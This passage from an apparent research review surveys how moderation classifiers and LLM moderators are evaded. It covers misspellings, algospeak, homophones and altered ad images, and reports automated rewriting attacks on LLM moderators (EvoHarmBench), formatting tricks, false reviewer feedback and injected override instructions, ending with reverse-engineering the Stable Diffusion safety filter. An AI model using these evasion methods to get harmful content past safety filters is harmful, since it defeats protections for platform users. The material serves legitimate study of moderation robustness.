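A drop in scores caused by retraining can also be mistaken for evasion. The average score of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts fell from 0.29 to 0.19 between the two dates. A researcher who altered those prompts in 2023 and compared the new scores with the published ones would have seen a drop even if the alterations had no effect. A sound test has to score the original and altered texts on the same day, and should record the date.

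### Audits and deliberate evaders

An audit measures how much hateful text a classifier passes when nobody adapts the text to it. Someone trying to evade the classifier can test several wordings and keep the one that works. Perspective passed 75.4 per cent of hateful ToxiGen statements, but that is an average over fixed texts, and we can't infer from it how many attempts an evader would need. Some evaders could also succeed less often than this, because a crude threat may be harder to disguise than a stereotype.

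Audits also can't show whether someone chose a stereotype over a slur to get past a filter. Showing that requires evidence about the writer, such as earlier attempts or a discussion of the filter.

The audits also do not show that an evader can turn explicit abuse into implicit abuse without weakening or obscuring it. Replacing a slur with a stereotype may lower the score, but it may also make the message less hurtful to its target or harder for others to understand. To test this, researchers would have to rewrite messages that a classifier had caught and ask readers whether the new versions meant the same. In their experiment with slurs, Shukla and colleagues did the reverse, changing messages that AutoMod had allowed into messages that it blocked.

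The audit also included a small test of deliberate changes, in which a language model made minor alterations, such as respellings, to 50 offensive terms. AutoMod stopped all of the unaltered terms but, for some types of alteration, only 4 per cent of the altered ones. It caught almost every variant of a few of the most notorious slurs. At the time of the audit, a Twitch user could therefore evade the filter by altering some offensive terms, and leaving out the slur would have been enough for most of the hateful messages in the main test.

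## Field observation of what people do on real platforms

The experiments and audits described so far used texts that researchers had chosen or altered. They show where classifiers fail, but not whether or how people on real platforms exploit those failures. To find out, researchers have collected odd spellings from public comments, interviewed users and searched social media for altered images.

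### Misspellings that people have written

In *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues gathered misspellings that people had written themselves. Programs that invent misspellings follow rules, such as swapping neighbouring letters, and often produce words that nobody would write. The researchers' method, ANTHRO, draws on 18.3 million texts from nine collections, including tweets, Wikipedia and Reddit comments, comments on news sites and search queries. They chose collections with a lot of offensive text because they expected to find more altered words there.

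ANTHRO looks for words that sound alike. It builds on Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with the same digit for similar sounds. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues extended the system to read look-alike characters as letters, so that "@" counts as "a", and to keep the first two letters for closer matches. "Democrats" and "demokRATs" then share the code DE5263, because "c" and "k" have the same digit.

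Sound alone would group some unrelated words, so ANTHRO also limits the edit distance, which is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. For a word w, it returns the set

{ v : code(v) = code(w) and distance(v, w) ≤ d }

With d set to 1, ANTHRO finds "demokRATs" for "democrats" but not "dirrrty" for "dirty", which takes two insertions.

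ANTHRO collected more than 600,000 spellings. People repeated letters, added hyphens, swapped in emoticons and used capitals to bring out a second word inside the first. Many of these writers were probably not trying to evade anything, since a jibe like "DemokRATs" draws attention to itself and other variants are typing errors.

To compare ANTHRO with three programs that invent misspellings, the team generated variants of offensive words and checked how many of those variants real commenters had used.

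| Source of the variants | Variants of five common offensive words used by at least 50 Reddit commenters | Variants of over 3,000 offensive words found in 34 million news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger (imitates typing errors) | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER (adds accents) | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug (uses look-alike characters) | 0% | 0.27% |

ANTHRO was bound to do well because its spellings came from people. The other programs' low figures are more informative because they suggest that some laboratory attacks test classifiers on spellings that rarely appear in real use. When crowdworkers compared altered comments from ANTHRO and TextBugger, they preferred ANTHRO's about 82 per cent of the time for keeping the meaning and 71 per cent for looking human. Professional annotators gave similar answers.

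Perspective worked fairly well on the human spellings. Le and colleagues took 200 toxic comments and replaced randomly chosen words with spellings that people had used. The precision they reported for Perspective fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when they altered a quarter of each sentence and to 0.82 when they altered half. Since all 200 comments were toxic, this "precision" is probably the share that Perspective flagged. Random replacement often leaves the insult intact, which may explain why the drop was so small.

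The same figure fell to 0.12 when a search program chose which words to alter and how. This result comes from a version of ANTHRO that could also use TextBugger's invented misspellings, although the paper's introduction credits it to ANTHRO itself. It therefore measures what a determined attacker with a program could do, and is little evidence of what ordinary commenters do.

The team made a BERT classifier harder to evade by retraining it on examples altered with human spellings from a separate set of news comments. A search restricted to ANTHRO's spellings evaded the original classifier on 71 to 82 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, and the retrained one on 30 to 41 per cent. The combined attack still succeeded on 67 to 72 per cent, down from 82 to 97 per cent. A spelling corrector, one of the remedies that Hosseini and colleagues proposed in 2017, helped less. It lowered TextBugger's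 success rate by 14.7 percentage points on average but ANTHRO's by only 7.5, because correctors are designed to fix the common mistakes that TextBugger imitates.

### Algospeak

Algospeak consists of substitute words, spellings and symbols that people use because they believe a platform's software suppresses the originals. Common examples are "unalived" for "killed" and "seggs" for "sex". Many people who use it are discussing health, sexuality or politics and have broken no rule. If a classifier would have wrongly flagged them, their substitutions prevent a false positive and are not evasion in the sense used so far. The classifier still receives the same kind of altered text from them as from people who are evading it.

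In June and July 2022, researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators, most of them in the United States. They found the creators by searching the app for 70 known algospeak terms and writing to 198 people who used them. They excluded videos that showed nudity, violence, crime or extremism, so the interviews cover subjects such as sex education, race and LGBTQ+ life, and provide no evidence about how abusers behave.

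The creators had worked out what they took to be TikTok's rules by trial and error. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, had a video removed under a bullying and harassment rule after writing the word "harassment" in it. The video stayed up if the creator disguised the word. All 19 creators said they had fewer problems when they used substitutes, but many thought that TikTok learned to recognise the substitutes over time. Daniel Klug, an algospeak researcher, likewise says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that people move on to new codes, images or gestures once the platform recognises a spelling.

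The participants' experiences are plausible, since classifiers often flag harmless uses of sensitive words, but they are not a test of whether TikTok treats videos with algospeak differently. The researchers selected people who already used algospeak, and nobody posted matching videos with and without the substitute words.

People also use algospeak for reasons other than evading a filter. Calhoun and Fawcett, in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, found that TikTok creators most often disguise words about race, gender and sex, but that the practice has spread to videos at little risk of removal, as a joke or a sign of political allegiance. Some users disguise words so that only certain people will understand them, according to *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024). Counting substitute words would therefore overstate how often people try to evade a classifier.

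The platforms deny that the practice is necessary. YouTube told BBC News for *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) that it "does not have a list of banned or restricted words", and Meta and TikTok said much the same. But a classifier can react strongly to a single word that is not on any list, as Perspective did with "idiot". The companies have also restricted content, sometimes in ways that users could not see. Leaked documents showed in 2019 that TikTok had told moderators to suppress videos by people they considered ugly, poor or disabled, and Meta openly limited political content between 2023 and 2025.

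A case from August 2025 shows how people can come to believe in a filter that may not exist. During protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, thousands of people posted about a "music festival" because they expected platforms to hide any mention of the protests. The linguist Adam Aleksic told his viewers there was no evidence of this suppression. Videos that used the code became more popular than ordinary protest videos, but he attributed this to viewers who enjoyed being in on the joke. The difference in popularity convinced people that the censorship was real. A creator who judges a substitute word by the number of views it brings can also mistake viewers' interest for evidence of a filter.

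Substitute terms can also confuse the audience. The comedian Alex Pearlman told BBC News that he began calling the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok removed several of his videos, but said much of his audience would not know whom he meant. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, measured the trade-off between evading moderation and being understood. They used a simulation because no large collection of real algospeak existed. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered between about 10 and 50 per cent of each one in seven ways. Language models then judged whether each version was misinformation and tried to restore the original words.

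Code words hid the meaning best. GPT-4o-mini missed half of the misinformation when statements contained an average of 2.7 code words, and a single code word reduced its success at restoring the original to 40 per cent. Misspellings hid less. The model could restore most of the words, and it flagged over 80 per cent of even the most heavily altered statements. No people took part, and a model is a poor substitute for an audience that already knows the code. Fillies and colleagues expect communities with shared references to understand much more heavily disguised statements.

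### Coded hostility and Chinese homophones

Abusive writers who can insinuate what they mean have less need for substitute words. Strathern and Pfeffer (2022), in *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, collected 266,579 tweets that mentioned the Twitter account of Amber Heard, an actress who had accused her former husband Johnny Depp of domestic violence. Two annotators read the 5,000 most retweeted. They labelled 35.6 per cent as explicit misogyny and 30.3 per cent as implicit misogyny, such as sarcasm or attacks on her credibility.

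Perspective gave the explicit tweets an average score of 0.572, the implicit ones 0.493 and the rest 0.193. The explicit and implicit tweets differed more in how their scores were distributed than in their averages. Scores for explicit tweets peaked above 0.7, while those for implicit tweets were spread almost evenly, with more very low scores than very high ones. Sarcastic tweets averaged only 0.356. A tweet calmly thanking Heard for proving that "male victims will never be taken seriously" scored 0.28.

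Some of these low scores may be correct, because the category of implicit misogyny is broad. It includes a tweet reporting a pro-Depp demonstration outside a film studio, which many readers would not call hateful. There is also no sign that the writers chose their wording with a classifier in mind.

Even when extremists use a code, it may not be the reason a post stays online. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) examined how the far right uses popular audio clips on TikTok and tracked which videos and accounts later disappeared. Very few did, even among those with explicit hate in the sound or text. The paper suggests this may be because TikTok relies on user reports. If undisguised hate also stays up, the survival of a coded video doesn't show that the code helped it evade moderation.

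Homophones, words that sound the same but are written differently, are an especially productive source of codes for Chinese writers. Strathern and Pfeffer summarise a 2015 study by Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, where activists replaced censored keywords with homophones. A filter that compares characters misses the replacement, but readers can recover the original word by sounding out the sentence. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues developed a mathematical method for choosing replacements and argued that censors would find it hard to counter.

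Homophones evade keyword filters more easily than classifiers, which could learn a popular homophone from examples. But the substitute is often an ordinary word, so a classifier that always treated it as suspicious would produce false positives. People use homophones in political posts in response to state censorship, but advertisers on the same site have also used them to sell pornography.

### Sexual advertisements on Tieba and Weibo

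In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied sexual images that advertisers had altered to pass automated filters. Between March and August 2018, they downloaded about 4.04 million images from Weibo and from Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum site. Both sites ban explicit content. Their program repeatedly checked the newest posts on Tieba's busiest forums to find images before anyone deleted them.

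They built a detector, Malèna, around two things an advertiser cannot avoid. An advertisement has to tell customers how to get in touch, so Malèna kept only images with text or a QR code. The advertisement also has to leave some of the sexual content visible, so Malèna located each person and examined that region separately, where noise elsewhere in the image could not interfere. The team then ran the images that Malèna judged explicit through four existing detectors and found 4,353 that got past at least one of them.

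The team first discarded every image that all four detectors caught. Of the altered advertisements that remained, Yahoo's open-source model caught 39.7 per cent, Baidu's service 35.5 per cent, Google's 30.1 per cent (1,310 images; the paper prints 30.9 per cent) and Clarifai's 28.5 per cent. All four missed the same 35.6 per cent. The detection rates for altered advertisements in general must be at least as high as these, and could be much higher if the team discarded many images.

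Malèna's accuracy is also uncertain. In a test on 250 altered advertisements and 250 other images, it detected 212 of the advertisements and wrongly flagged 21 of the others. At that rate, it would wrongly flag over 300,000 of four million images, far more than the 4,353 it reported. Either the test images were unusually difficult or the team removed false alarms afterwards. The paper describes the images as "confirmed" but does not explain how they were confirmed.

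The alterations were crude. Almost half of the images had added noise, about a third had something covering part of the picture, a quarter were rotated and a fifth were blurred. Changes of colour, texture or transparency were rare. To test whether such changes affect detection, the team applied five kinds of alteration to 250 unaltered pornographic images. Google's and Yahoo's detectors both did worse on the altered images, although some changes had much less effect than others.

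Yuan and colleagues also looked for the attack that dominates academic research, in which a program uses gradients to calculate a change too small for people to see, but found no examples. Malèna could have detected such images, since it caught 196 of the 200 that the team made. Apparently, visible distortion worked well enough for the advertisers, and their customers did not mind a poor picture.

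They also disguised the text in their images. In more than 200 images, they replaced sensitive words with homophones, slang or emojis. They often called the messaging service QQ "penguin", after its logo. A common open-source scanner could not read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes, but those codes still worked in WeChat, the app that customers were likely to use.

The 4,353 images came from far fewer independent advertisers. The three largest campaigns account for 2,458 of them, and 1,238 images in the largest campaign were variations on a single picture. If the seller had chosen a picture that detectors recognised more easily, the results for the whole collection could have been quite different.

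Some accounts were banned even though their images had got past a detector. By 30 August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active. Yuan and colleagues had stopped collecting from Tieba six weeks before that date but from Weibo only five days before, so the difference doesn't prove that Weibo was more lenient. A smaller check of 80,000 images from popular tweets found only six altered advertisements. The team thinks China's stricter rules give advertisers there more reason to disguise their images.

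### Attempts that leave no trace

A researcher who collects public posts can't see attempts that the platform blocked at upload. The 4,353 advertisements could be what remained of 5,000 attempts or of five million. The researcher also misses any message disguised too well to recognise. The number of attempts and the share that succeed are therefore unknown.

How researchers choose their material adds to the problem. Searching for known algospeak finds people who use codes that journalists have already reported. Agyo (2026) selected about 400 posts from Twitter, TikTok, Facebook and Reddit for their relevance to censorship and language, so the sample is suitable for describing techniques but cannot show how common they are. The same is true of EvoHarmBench, a collection of real evasive posts. Strathern and Pfeffer collected their tweets in January 2022, up to three years after people wrote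 them, so their data lacks anything Twitter had removed by then.

Platforms could fill some of these gaps, since they hold records of what they block. TikTok, Meta and YouTube told BBC News that they regularly publish details of their moderation decisions, but their answers included no figures on evasion. Counts of removed posts would not provide those figures, because a post that passes the classifier unnoticed does not lead to a moderation decision. To estimate how often evasion succeeds, a platform would have to randomly sample everything people tried to post, including what it blocked, and have reviewers who know the current codes read the sample.

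## Experiments on large language models used as moderators

Most of the classifiers in the earlier experiments react to particular words and often misjudge the sentences containing them. Large language models handle misspellings, irony and quotation much better, which should make them harder to evade. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, LLM moderators usually caught more abuse than older classifiers when nobody had adapted the text to get past them. However, they still passed most posts that a program repeatedly rewrote in response to their decisions, and they missed messages that readers recognize by how the text looks on the screen.

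### How an LLM moderator reaches a decision

An LLM moderator receives a rule and a post together as text and writes an answer. A fixed-label classifier such as Perspective learns its categories during training, so a developer who wants to add one has to collect labelled examples and train it again. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, tested seven models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Their prompt told the model that it was a moderator, gave Bluesky's definition of a rude post ("Rude or impolite, including crude language and disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose") and asked for "yes" or "no". To test for threats or intolerance, they only had to change the definition.

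An LLM also learns from far more text than any set of labelled comments contains, so it may recognise a stereotype or nickname that no annotator labelled. It copes well with altered spelling too. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* that many LLMs still performed well when nearly every word had its letters shuffled, or when invisible characters outnumbered the visible ones several times over. Tokenisation breaks such text into unusual fragments, but the model can often still work out the words.

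An LLM can give different answers to the same question. When Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same chatbot requests and emails to five LLMs in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, between 4.0 and 8.6 per cent of the decisions changed. A writer may therefore sometimes get a blocked post through by resubmitting it. The model also reads its instructions and the post as a single text, so a writer can try to give it orders in the post. But telling the moderator to ignore its question, or offering an excuse for the request, got at most 6 per cent of blocked requests through.

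People can also argue with an LLM. On some platforms, a human reviewer comments on the model's judgement and the model then reconsiders. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models false feedback from an invented reviewer. The most damaging kind of feedback reduced the share of hateful posts that Gemini 2.5 recognised from 89 to 54 per cent, and the share that GPT-5.1 recognised from 78 to 56 per cent. Perspective cannot receive such feedback. The posts themselves did not change, and ordinary commenters normally can't submit reviewer feedback, so this is a risk from dishonest reviewers and not evasion in the usual sense.

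### Text that nobody adapted to the model

On ordinary Bluesky posts, the seven models agreed with the platform's moderation decisions 84 to 98 per cent of the time. Rudeness was the hardest category, with agreement between 84 and 91 per cent. Human agreement on rudeness was similar, ranging from 83 to 92 per cent among Bluesky's moderators and two of the researchers, who labelled the same posts. Chou and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which LLMs from OpenAI and Google clearly outperformed Perspective on comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan.

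A comparison in *Optimus* (2025) gave a similar result. Classifiers built on Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat had an average F1 of 90.3 per cent, compared with 74.5 per cent for an older version of OpenAI's moderation service and 70 per cent for Perspective. The LLaMA classifiers may have had an advantage because the team that ran the comparison also built them.

The gain on implicit hate is probably the most important. In the 2024 audit, Perspective and OpenAI's service each missed more than half of the hateful posts in SBIC. When Lu and colleagues tested LLMs on posts from the same collection, before introducing any false feedback, GPT-5.1 missed 22 per cent of the hateful ones and Gemini 2.5 missed 11 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the two teams selected their posts separately and may have used different criteria for what counted as hateful, but the difference is large.

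The LLMs also flagged many harmless posts. On SBIC, GPT-5.1 flagged 10 per cent of the harmless posts and Gemini 2.5 flagged 20 per cent. On a second collection, which focuses on implicit hate, GPT-5.1 missed 24 per cent of the hateful posts and flagged 23 per cent of the harmless ones, while Gemini 2.5 missed 14 per cent and flagged 33 per cent.

Small classifiers can apparently outperform LLMs when their developers have training data that matches the task. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, had the best result for toxicity, with an accuracy of 0.79. Asking the LLMs to reason step by step helped very little. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports that LLM-based moderators remain weak on subtle hate speech and on implicit racial and gender bias.

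LLMs also did better than Perspective against older attack programs. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* tests thirteen moderation systems against DeepWordBug and TextBugger, two programs that alter spellings. GPT-4o missed 8 to 9 per cent of the altered texts, and Perspective missed about 32 per cent. Much of that gap existed before the attack, since Perspective missed up to 38 per cent of the unaltered sentences in some categories and GPT-4o missed at most 11 per cent. But the smallest version of ShieldGemma, which is also an LLM, did worse than Perspective, missing 62 per cent of the altered texts.

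### Fixed disguises in Chinese

Chinese writers can disguise a word by using homophones or by altering its characters, most of which are made of parts shared with other characters. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) tested nine LLMs on toxic text altered in eight ways. OpenAI's o3-mini caught 91.8 per cent of the unaltered texts and an average of 70.1 per cent of the altered ones. GPT-4o's detection rate fell less, from 81.3 to 72.6 per cent. Homophones were the most effective disguise, and both models caught just under half of the texts that contained them. Switching to traditional characters, which many Chinese speakers use every day, did not help texts evade detection.

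Newer models' detection fell less in a test of visual disguises. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on texts with characters split into their parts or with those parts replaced by similar-looking symbols from other scripts. The share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points, and by 12.5 points when the changes ran through the whole text. The disguises were easy for people to read, and two annotators identified 99 per cent of the altered characters without any context.

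The models became less reliable in both directions. The share of acceptable texts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 percentage points, and only 75.7 per cent of their correct decisions on the original texts remained correct. Adding a warning about disguised characters to the prompt made little difference.

Both studies chose their alterations in advance, so neither tested a writer who responds to a block by trying something else.

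### EvoHarmBench

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) builds that kind of adaptation into a test. The team, mostly at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, started with 5,002 Chinese posts from shopping, social media and local-service platforms, all of which had escaped moderation until users reported them. About a thousand posts fall into each of five categories: abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that diverts customers elsewhere. Professional moderators recorded what each post really meant and how its writer had disguised it. The team then grouped posts with similar messages and disguises into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts each.

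For every cluster, a program repeats four steps:

1. A language model rewrites all the posts in the cluster, following a written strategy.
2. The moderator under test reads each rewrite and returns a verdict with a short reason.
3. The rewriting model compares each rewrite with the original and rates how recognisable the harmful meaning still is.
4. The same model reviews the verdicts, reasons and ratings and proposes a better strategy. The program adopts the proposal only if it scores higher than the current strategy.

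After twelve rounds, the program reports the result of the best strategy it found. Like the searches that altered one text at a time, this one is guided by scores, but its goal is a method that works on a whole family of posts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did the rewriting, rating and reviewing in the main experiment. The team chose it because it was less likely to refuse than other leading models.

The score of a strategy on a cluster of n posts is

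score = (1/n) × Σ (passed × recognisability)

where "passed" is 1 if the moderator let the rewrite through and 0 if it did not, and recognisability runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two means that a rewrite earns nothing if the moderator blocks it or if its meaning has disappeared. The study's main result is a simpler figure, the readable success rate. It is the share of rewrites that passed and have a recognisability of at least 0.5.

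Suppose a cluster contains four posts, and a strategy produces these rewrites:

| Rewrite | Passed | Recognisability | Product | Readable success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | no |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | no |
| D | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | yes |

The products add up to 1.9, so the score is 1.9 / 4 = 0.475. Two of the four rewrites count as successes, which gives a readable success rate of 50 per cent. Rewrite B got past the moderator but had lost too much of its meaning, and C was perfectly clear but the moderator blocked it. (The numbers are invented. The real ratings come from a five-point scale, so they move in steps of 0.25.)

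The most important comparison is in an appendix to the paper, where the same moderators judged the 5,002 posts once, as originally written.

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Readable success rate after twelve rounds | Same, abuse only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
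| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

On average, the seven leading models caught about 62 per cent of posts that had fooled the platforms. This doesn't prove that the models are better overall than the systems the platforms were using. The collection contains only posts that those systems missed, so it excludes any that they caught and an LLM would have missed.

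Twelve rounds of rewriting more than doubled the average miss rate. Most of the increase came in the early rounds, after which the rate levelled off. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with an average success rate of 62.5 per cent, compared with 91.7 per cent for pornography and 89.8 per cent for gambling and fraud. This may be because keeping a reworded insult insulting is harder than getting an advertiser's offer across. For a site mainly concerned with abusive comments, the last column is a better guide than the overall figure.

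The attack succeeded more often against small open-source models, at an average rate of 91.2 per cent. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three of these models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2 to 89.1 per cent against one model, barely changed against another (91.2 to 91.4) and rose from 90.6 to 92.5 per cent against the third. Training on fixed examples apparently did little to prepare the models for disguises that changed in response to their decisions.

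### What the attack depended on

Unlike an ordinary user, the program received a reason for every decision and could submit up to 300 rewrites per cluster without losing its account. A transfer test provides a partial check on how much this matters. The team showed rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, unchanged, to the other two models. Between 49 and 55 per cent still succeeded. Those models had missed 32 to 37 per cent of the original posts, so the rewrites kept part of their benefit even against a moderator that the program had never queried.

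The choice of rewriting model mattered even more. When Qwen3-32B replaced DeepSeek, the success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 73.0 to 39.9 per cent, barely above the 37.1 per cent of original posts that Gemini missed without any rewriting. With GPT-5.5 it fell to 12.3 per cent, mainly because GPT-5.5 answered 79 per cent of the requests with refusals, warnings or harmless text. The replacement models also rated recognisability, so stricter ratings may explain some of the fall. Still, the 80.3 per cent figure applies to an attacker with a capable and cooperative model, and people without one might do much worse.

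The instructions to the moderators probably raised the figure too, because they told the models to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient, so as not to disturb ordinary users. Jian and colleagues argue that this leniency can't explain the increase, because the same instructions applied to the original posts. But it likely helped the rewrites more than the originals, since disguising a post makes the evidence less clear. A stricter prompt would presumably catch more rewrites but also flag more harmless posts. The study contains no harmless posts, so it can't show how many more would be flagged.

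Li and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on harmful requests to a chatbot, which are a different kind of text from social media posts. Padding the requests with long harmless passages, which had worked on the classifiers of 2018, got at most 5 per cent of blocked requests past any of the LLMs. But adding a single sentence that changed what the message asked for led GPT-6 Astra to pass 56 per cent of the requests it had blocked. Some of those decisions may have been correct, because the new version asked for something less harmful.

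### What readers see and what models read

The main experiment in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, exploits a different weakness. A person notices a page's emphasis and arrangement before reading every word, but a text moderator receives one long sequence of characters, in which most of that visual information is missing or hard to interpret. The team hid short harmful sentences in friendly reviews, so the moderator received mostly harmless text. They used formatting to make the harmful words stand out to a reader.

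This method builds on an older weakness, which is that harmless padding can help harmful text evade a classifier. Mixing the harmful words into a review, with no visual cues, got about 70 per cent of the texts past Perspective. One of the visual presentations raised that to 99 per cent.

The thirteen systems included hosted services such as Perspective, Azure AI Content Safety and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, as well as language models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama Guard 3. The attack needed only black-box access. On the first attempt, GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 89–100 per cent, depending on the category of harm, to 2–4 per cent. Llama Guard 3 caught 75 to 98 per cent of the unaltered sentences but none of the altered ones. Azure's service performed best, but caught no more than 17 per cent of the altered sentences in any category.

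The attacker could then try up to two more presentations of any text the system had caught. After three queries, the detection rate was below 1 per cent, while more than 86 per cent of human readers could recognise the harmful content.

The LLMs' better understanding of language gave them no advantage here. Four older open-source classifiers based on BERT and related models still caught 12 to 16 per cent of the texts after three attempts, although they had caught only 60 to 69 per cent of the unaltered sentences. The presentations in that test were not exactly the same, so the ranking is uncertain. The LLMs in this study are also older than those in EvoHarmBench, and the results do not show how GPT-5.5 or its successors would perform.

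### Whether people still understood the text

The two studies support their claims about readability very differently. In EvoHarmBench, DeepSeek saw the original text when it rated each rewrite, and a rating of 3 out of 5 was enough for a success. For advertisements containing contact details, a 3 meant that recovering those details took considerable reasoning. The first strategy in each search also asked for text that someone who had seen the original could easily connect with it. Readers on a real platform have not seen the original, so the ratings show that the meaning was still present, but not that a stranger would find it. People who already know a community's coded language might understand the rewrites without the original.

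Jian and colleagues had people check a sample of 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator. The reviewers agreed that the harmful meaning survived in 228 of the 272 rewrites that DeepSeek had rated as recognisable, or 83.8 per cent. They also found it in 128 of the 166 that DeepSeek had rated as unrecognisable. (The counts contain a small error, since the team says it drew only 260 rewrites with high ratings.)

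The paper calls its success rate a conservative lower bound because DeepSeek overlooked so many readable rewrites, but that is not certain. If the same proportions hold for the seven leading models, people would confirm about 67 of the 80.3 percentage points. Rewrites that passed with a low rating would add at most 15 points, and only if the moderators had blocked nothing else. A rate based on human judgement would then lie between about 67 and 83 per cent, still far above the 38.4 per cent for the original posts.

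The USENIX study tested whether people could recognise the harmful content in altered texts. First, 120 people compared pairs of texts and chose the one in which the harmful content was easier to recognise. Another 250 people then read 21 altered texts each on a phone and typed out any harmful words they found. The team compared these answers with the hidden sentences and corrected people who claimed to have seen something but typed only words from the surrounding review. Between 72 and 92 per cent of readers recognised the harmful content, depending on how it was presented, and the attack used only presentations in which at least 80 per cent had recognised it.

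Typed answers are stronger evidence than ratings, because participants had to recover the message from the altered text alone. In separate surveys that contained only harmless texts, people reported harmful content about 3 per cent of the time, so they were not simply reporting harm everywhere. However, the 86 per cent figure describes how well people read a type of presentation, not how well they read the particular texts that got past each moderator. Participants also knew to look for harmful language, and someone scrolling through reviews without that warning would probably notice less of it.

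## Inspection of the Stable Diffusion safety filter

Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released to the public in August 2022, came with a filter against explicit images. No documentation explained how the filter worked, but anyone could download its code and parameters, so researchers did not have to guess from its outputs alone, as they do with a hosted moderator. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the code of version 1.4 to work out how the filter operated. They found that it checked only for sexual content, and that it could miss even that when an image showed many other things as well.

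### From image to decision

The filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model whose separate image and text encoders produce embeddings in the same space. During training, CLIP learns to make an image's embedding more similar to that of its caption and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch (Kazemi, Chegini et al., 2024, *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*). A picture of a dog therefore ends up closer to the word "dog" than to the word "car".

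A developer can turn this into a classifier without collecting any labelled examples. It is enough to choose a word for the forbidden content, store its embedding and measure how close each new image comes to it. Stable Diffusion's filter stores 17 such embeddings, which Rando and colleagues call concepts, and works in four steps:

1. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the user's prompt.
2. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into an embedding of 768 numbers.
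3. The filter calculates the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of the 17 concepts.
4. If any similarity is above the threshold for that concept, the user receives a black image.

The rule for blocking an image is therefore

cos(image, concept i) > threshold i, for at least one i from 1 to 17

The filter flags an image that matches any one concept, however low its similarity to the other 16. The thresholds range from 0.18 to 0.22, on a measure whose maximum is 1. Even a fitting caption seldom has a similarity close to 1 with its image, because CLIP tends to keep images and text in separate parts of the embedding space, a known gap mentioned in *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025).

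Three further "special care" concepts make the filter stricter. If an image is above the threshold for any of them, the filter adds 0.01 to its similarity to each of the 17 main concepts, which has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.185 to a concept whose threshold is 0.19. Normally it passes, but after a special-care match it counts as 0.195 and the filter blocks it. The adjustment is small, though the highest and lowest thresholds are only 0.04 apart. (The pseudocode in the appendix by Rando and colleagues has this step the wrong way round, with the stricter setting applying when there is no match. Their main text and the code from Hugging Face (2023), the company whose software library includes the filter, both have it as described here.)

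*Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) reproduces the warning that accompanies a black image. The warning suggests trying again with a different prompt or seed (the number that sets the random starting point for an image). This is sensible advice for someone whose harmless picture was blocked, but an evader can also retry without penalty, since the same prompt with another seed produces a slightly different image with slightly different similarity scores.

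### Recovering the hidden words

The developers published the concept embeddings but not the words behind them. *Add safety module functionality to readme*, by the Hugging Face contributor natolambert, added a note to the model's documentation saying the concepts were "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". Each embedding is a list of 768 numbers, and nobody can read the word directly from it.

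Rando and colleagues compared the embeddings to hashed passwords. A careful website stores a password's hash instead of the password itself. The hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to perform and impractical to reverse. Someone who steals the hashes can run the same calculation on a long list of likely passwords and look for a match. This is called a dictionary attack, and it works when the password is easy to guess. The words in the filter were easy to guess because there are a limited number of short English phrases for things a developer would want to keep out of generated images.

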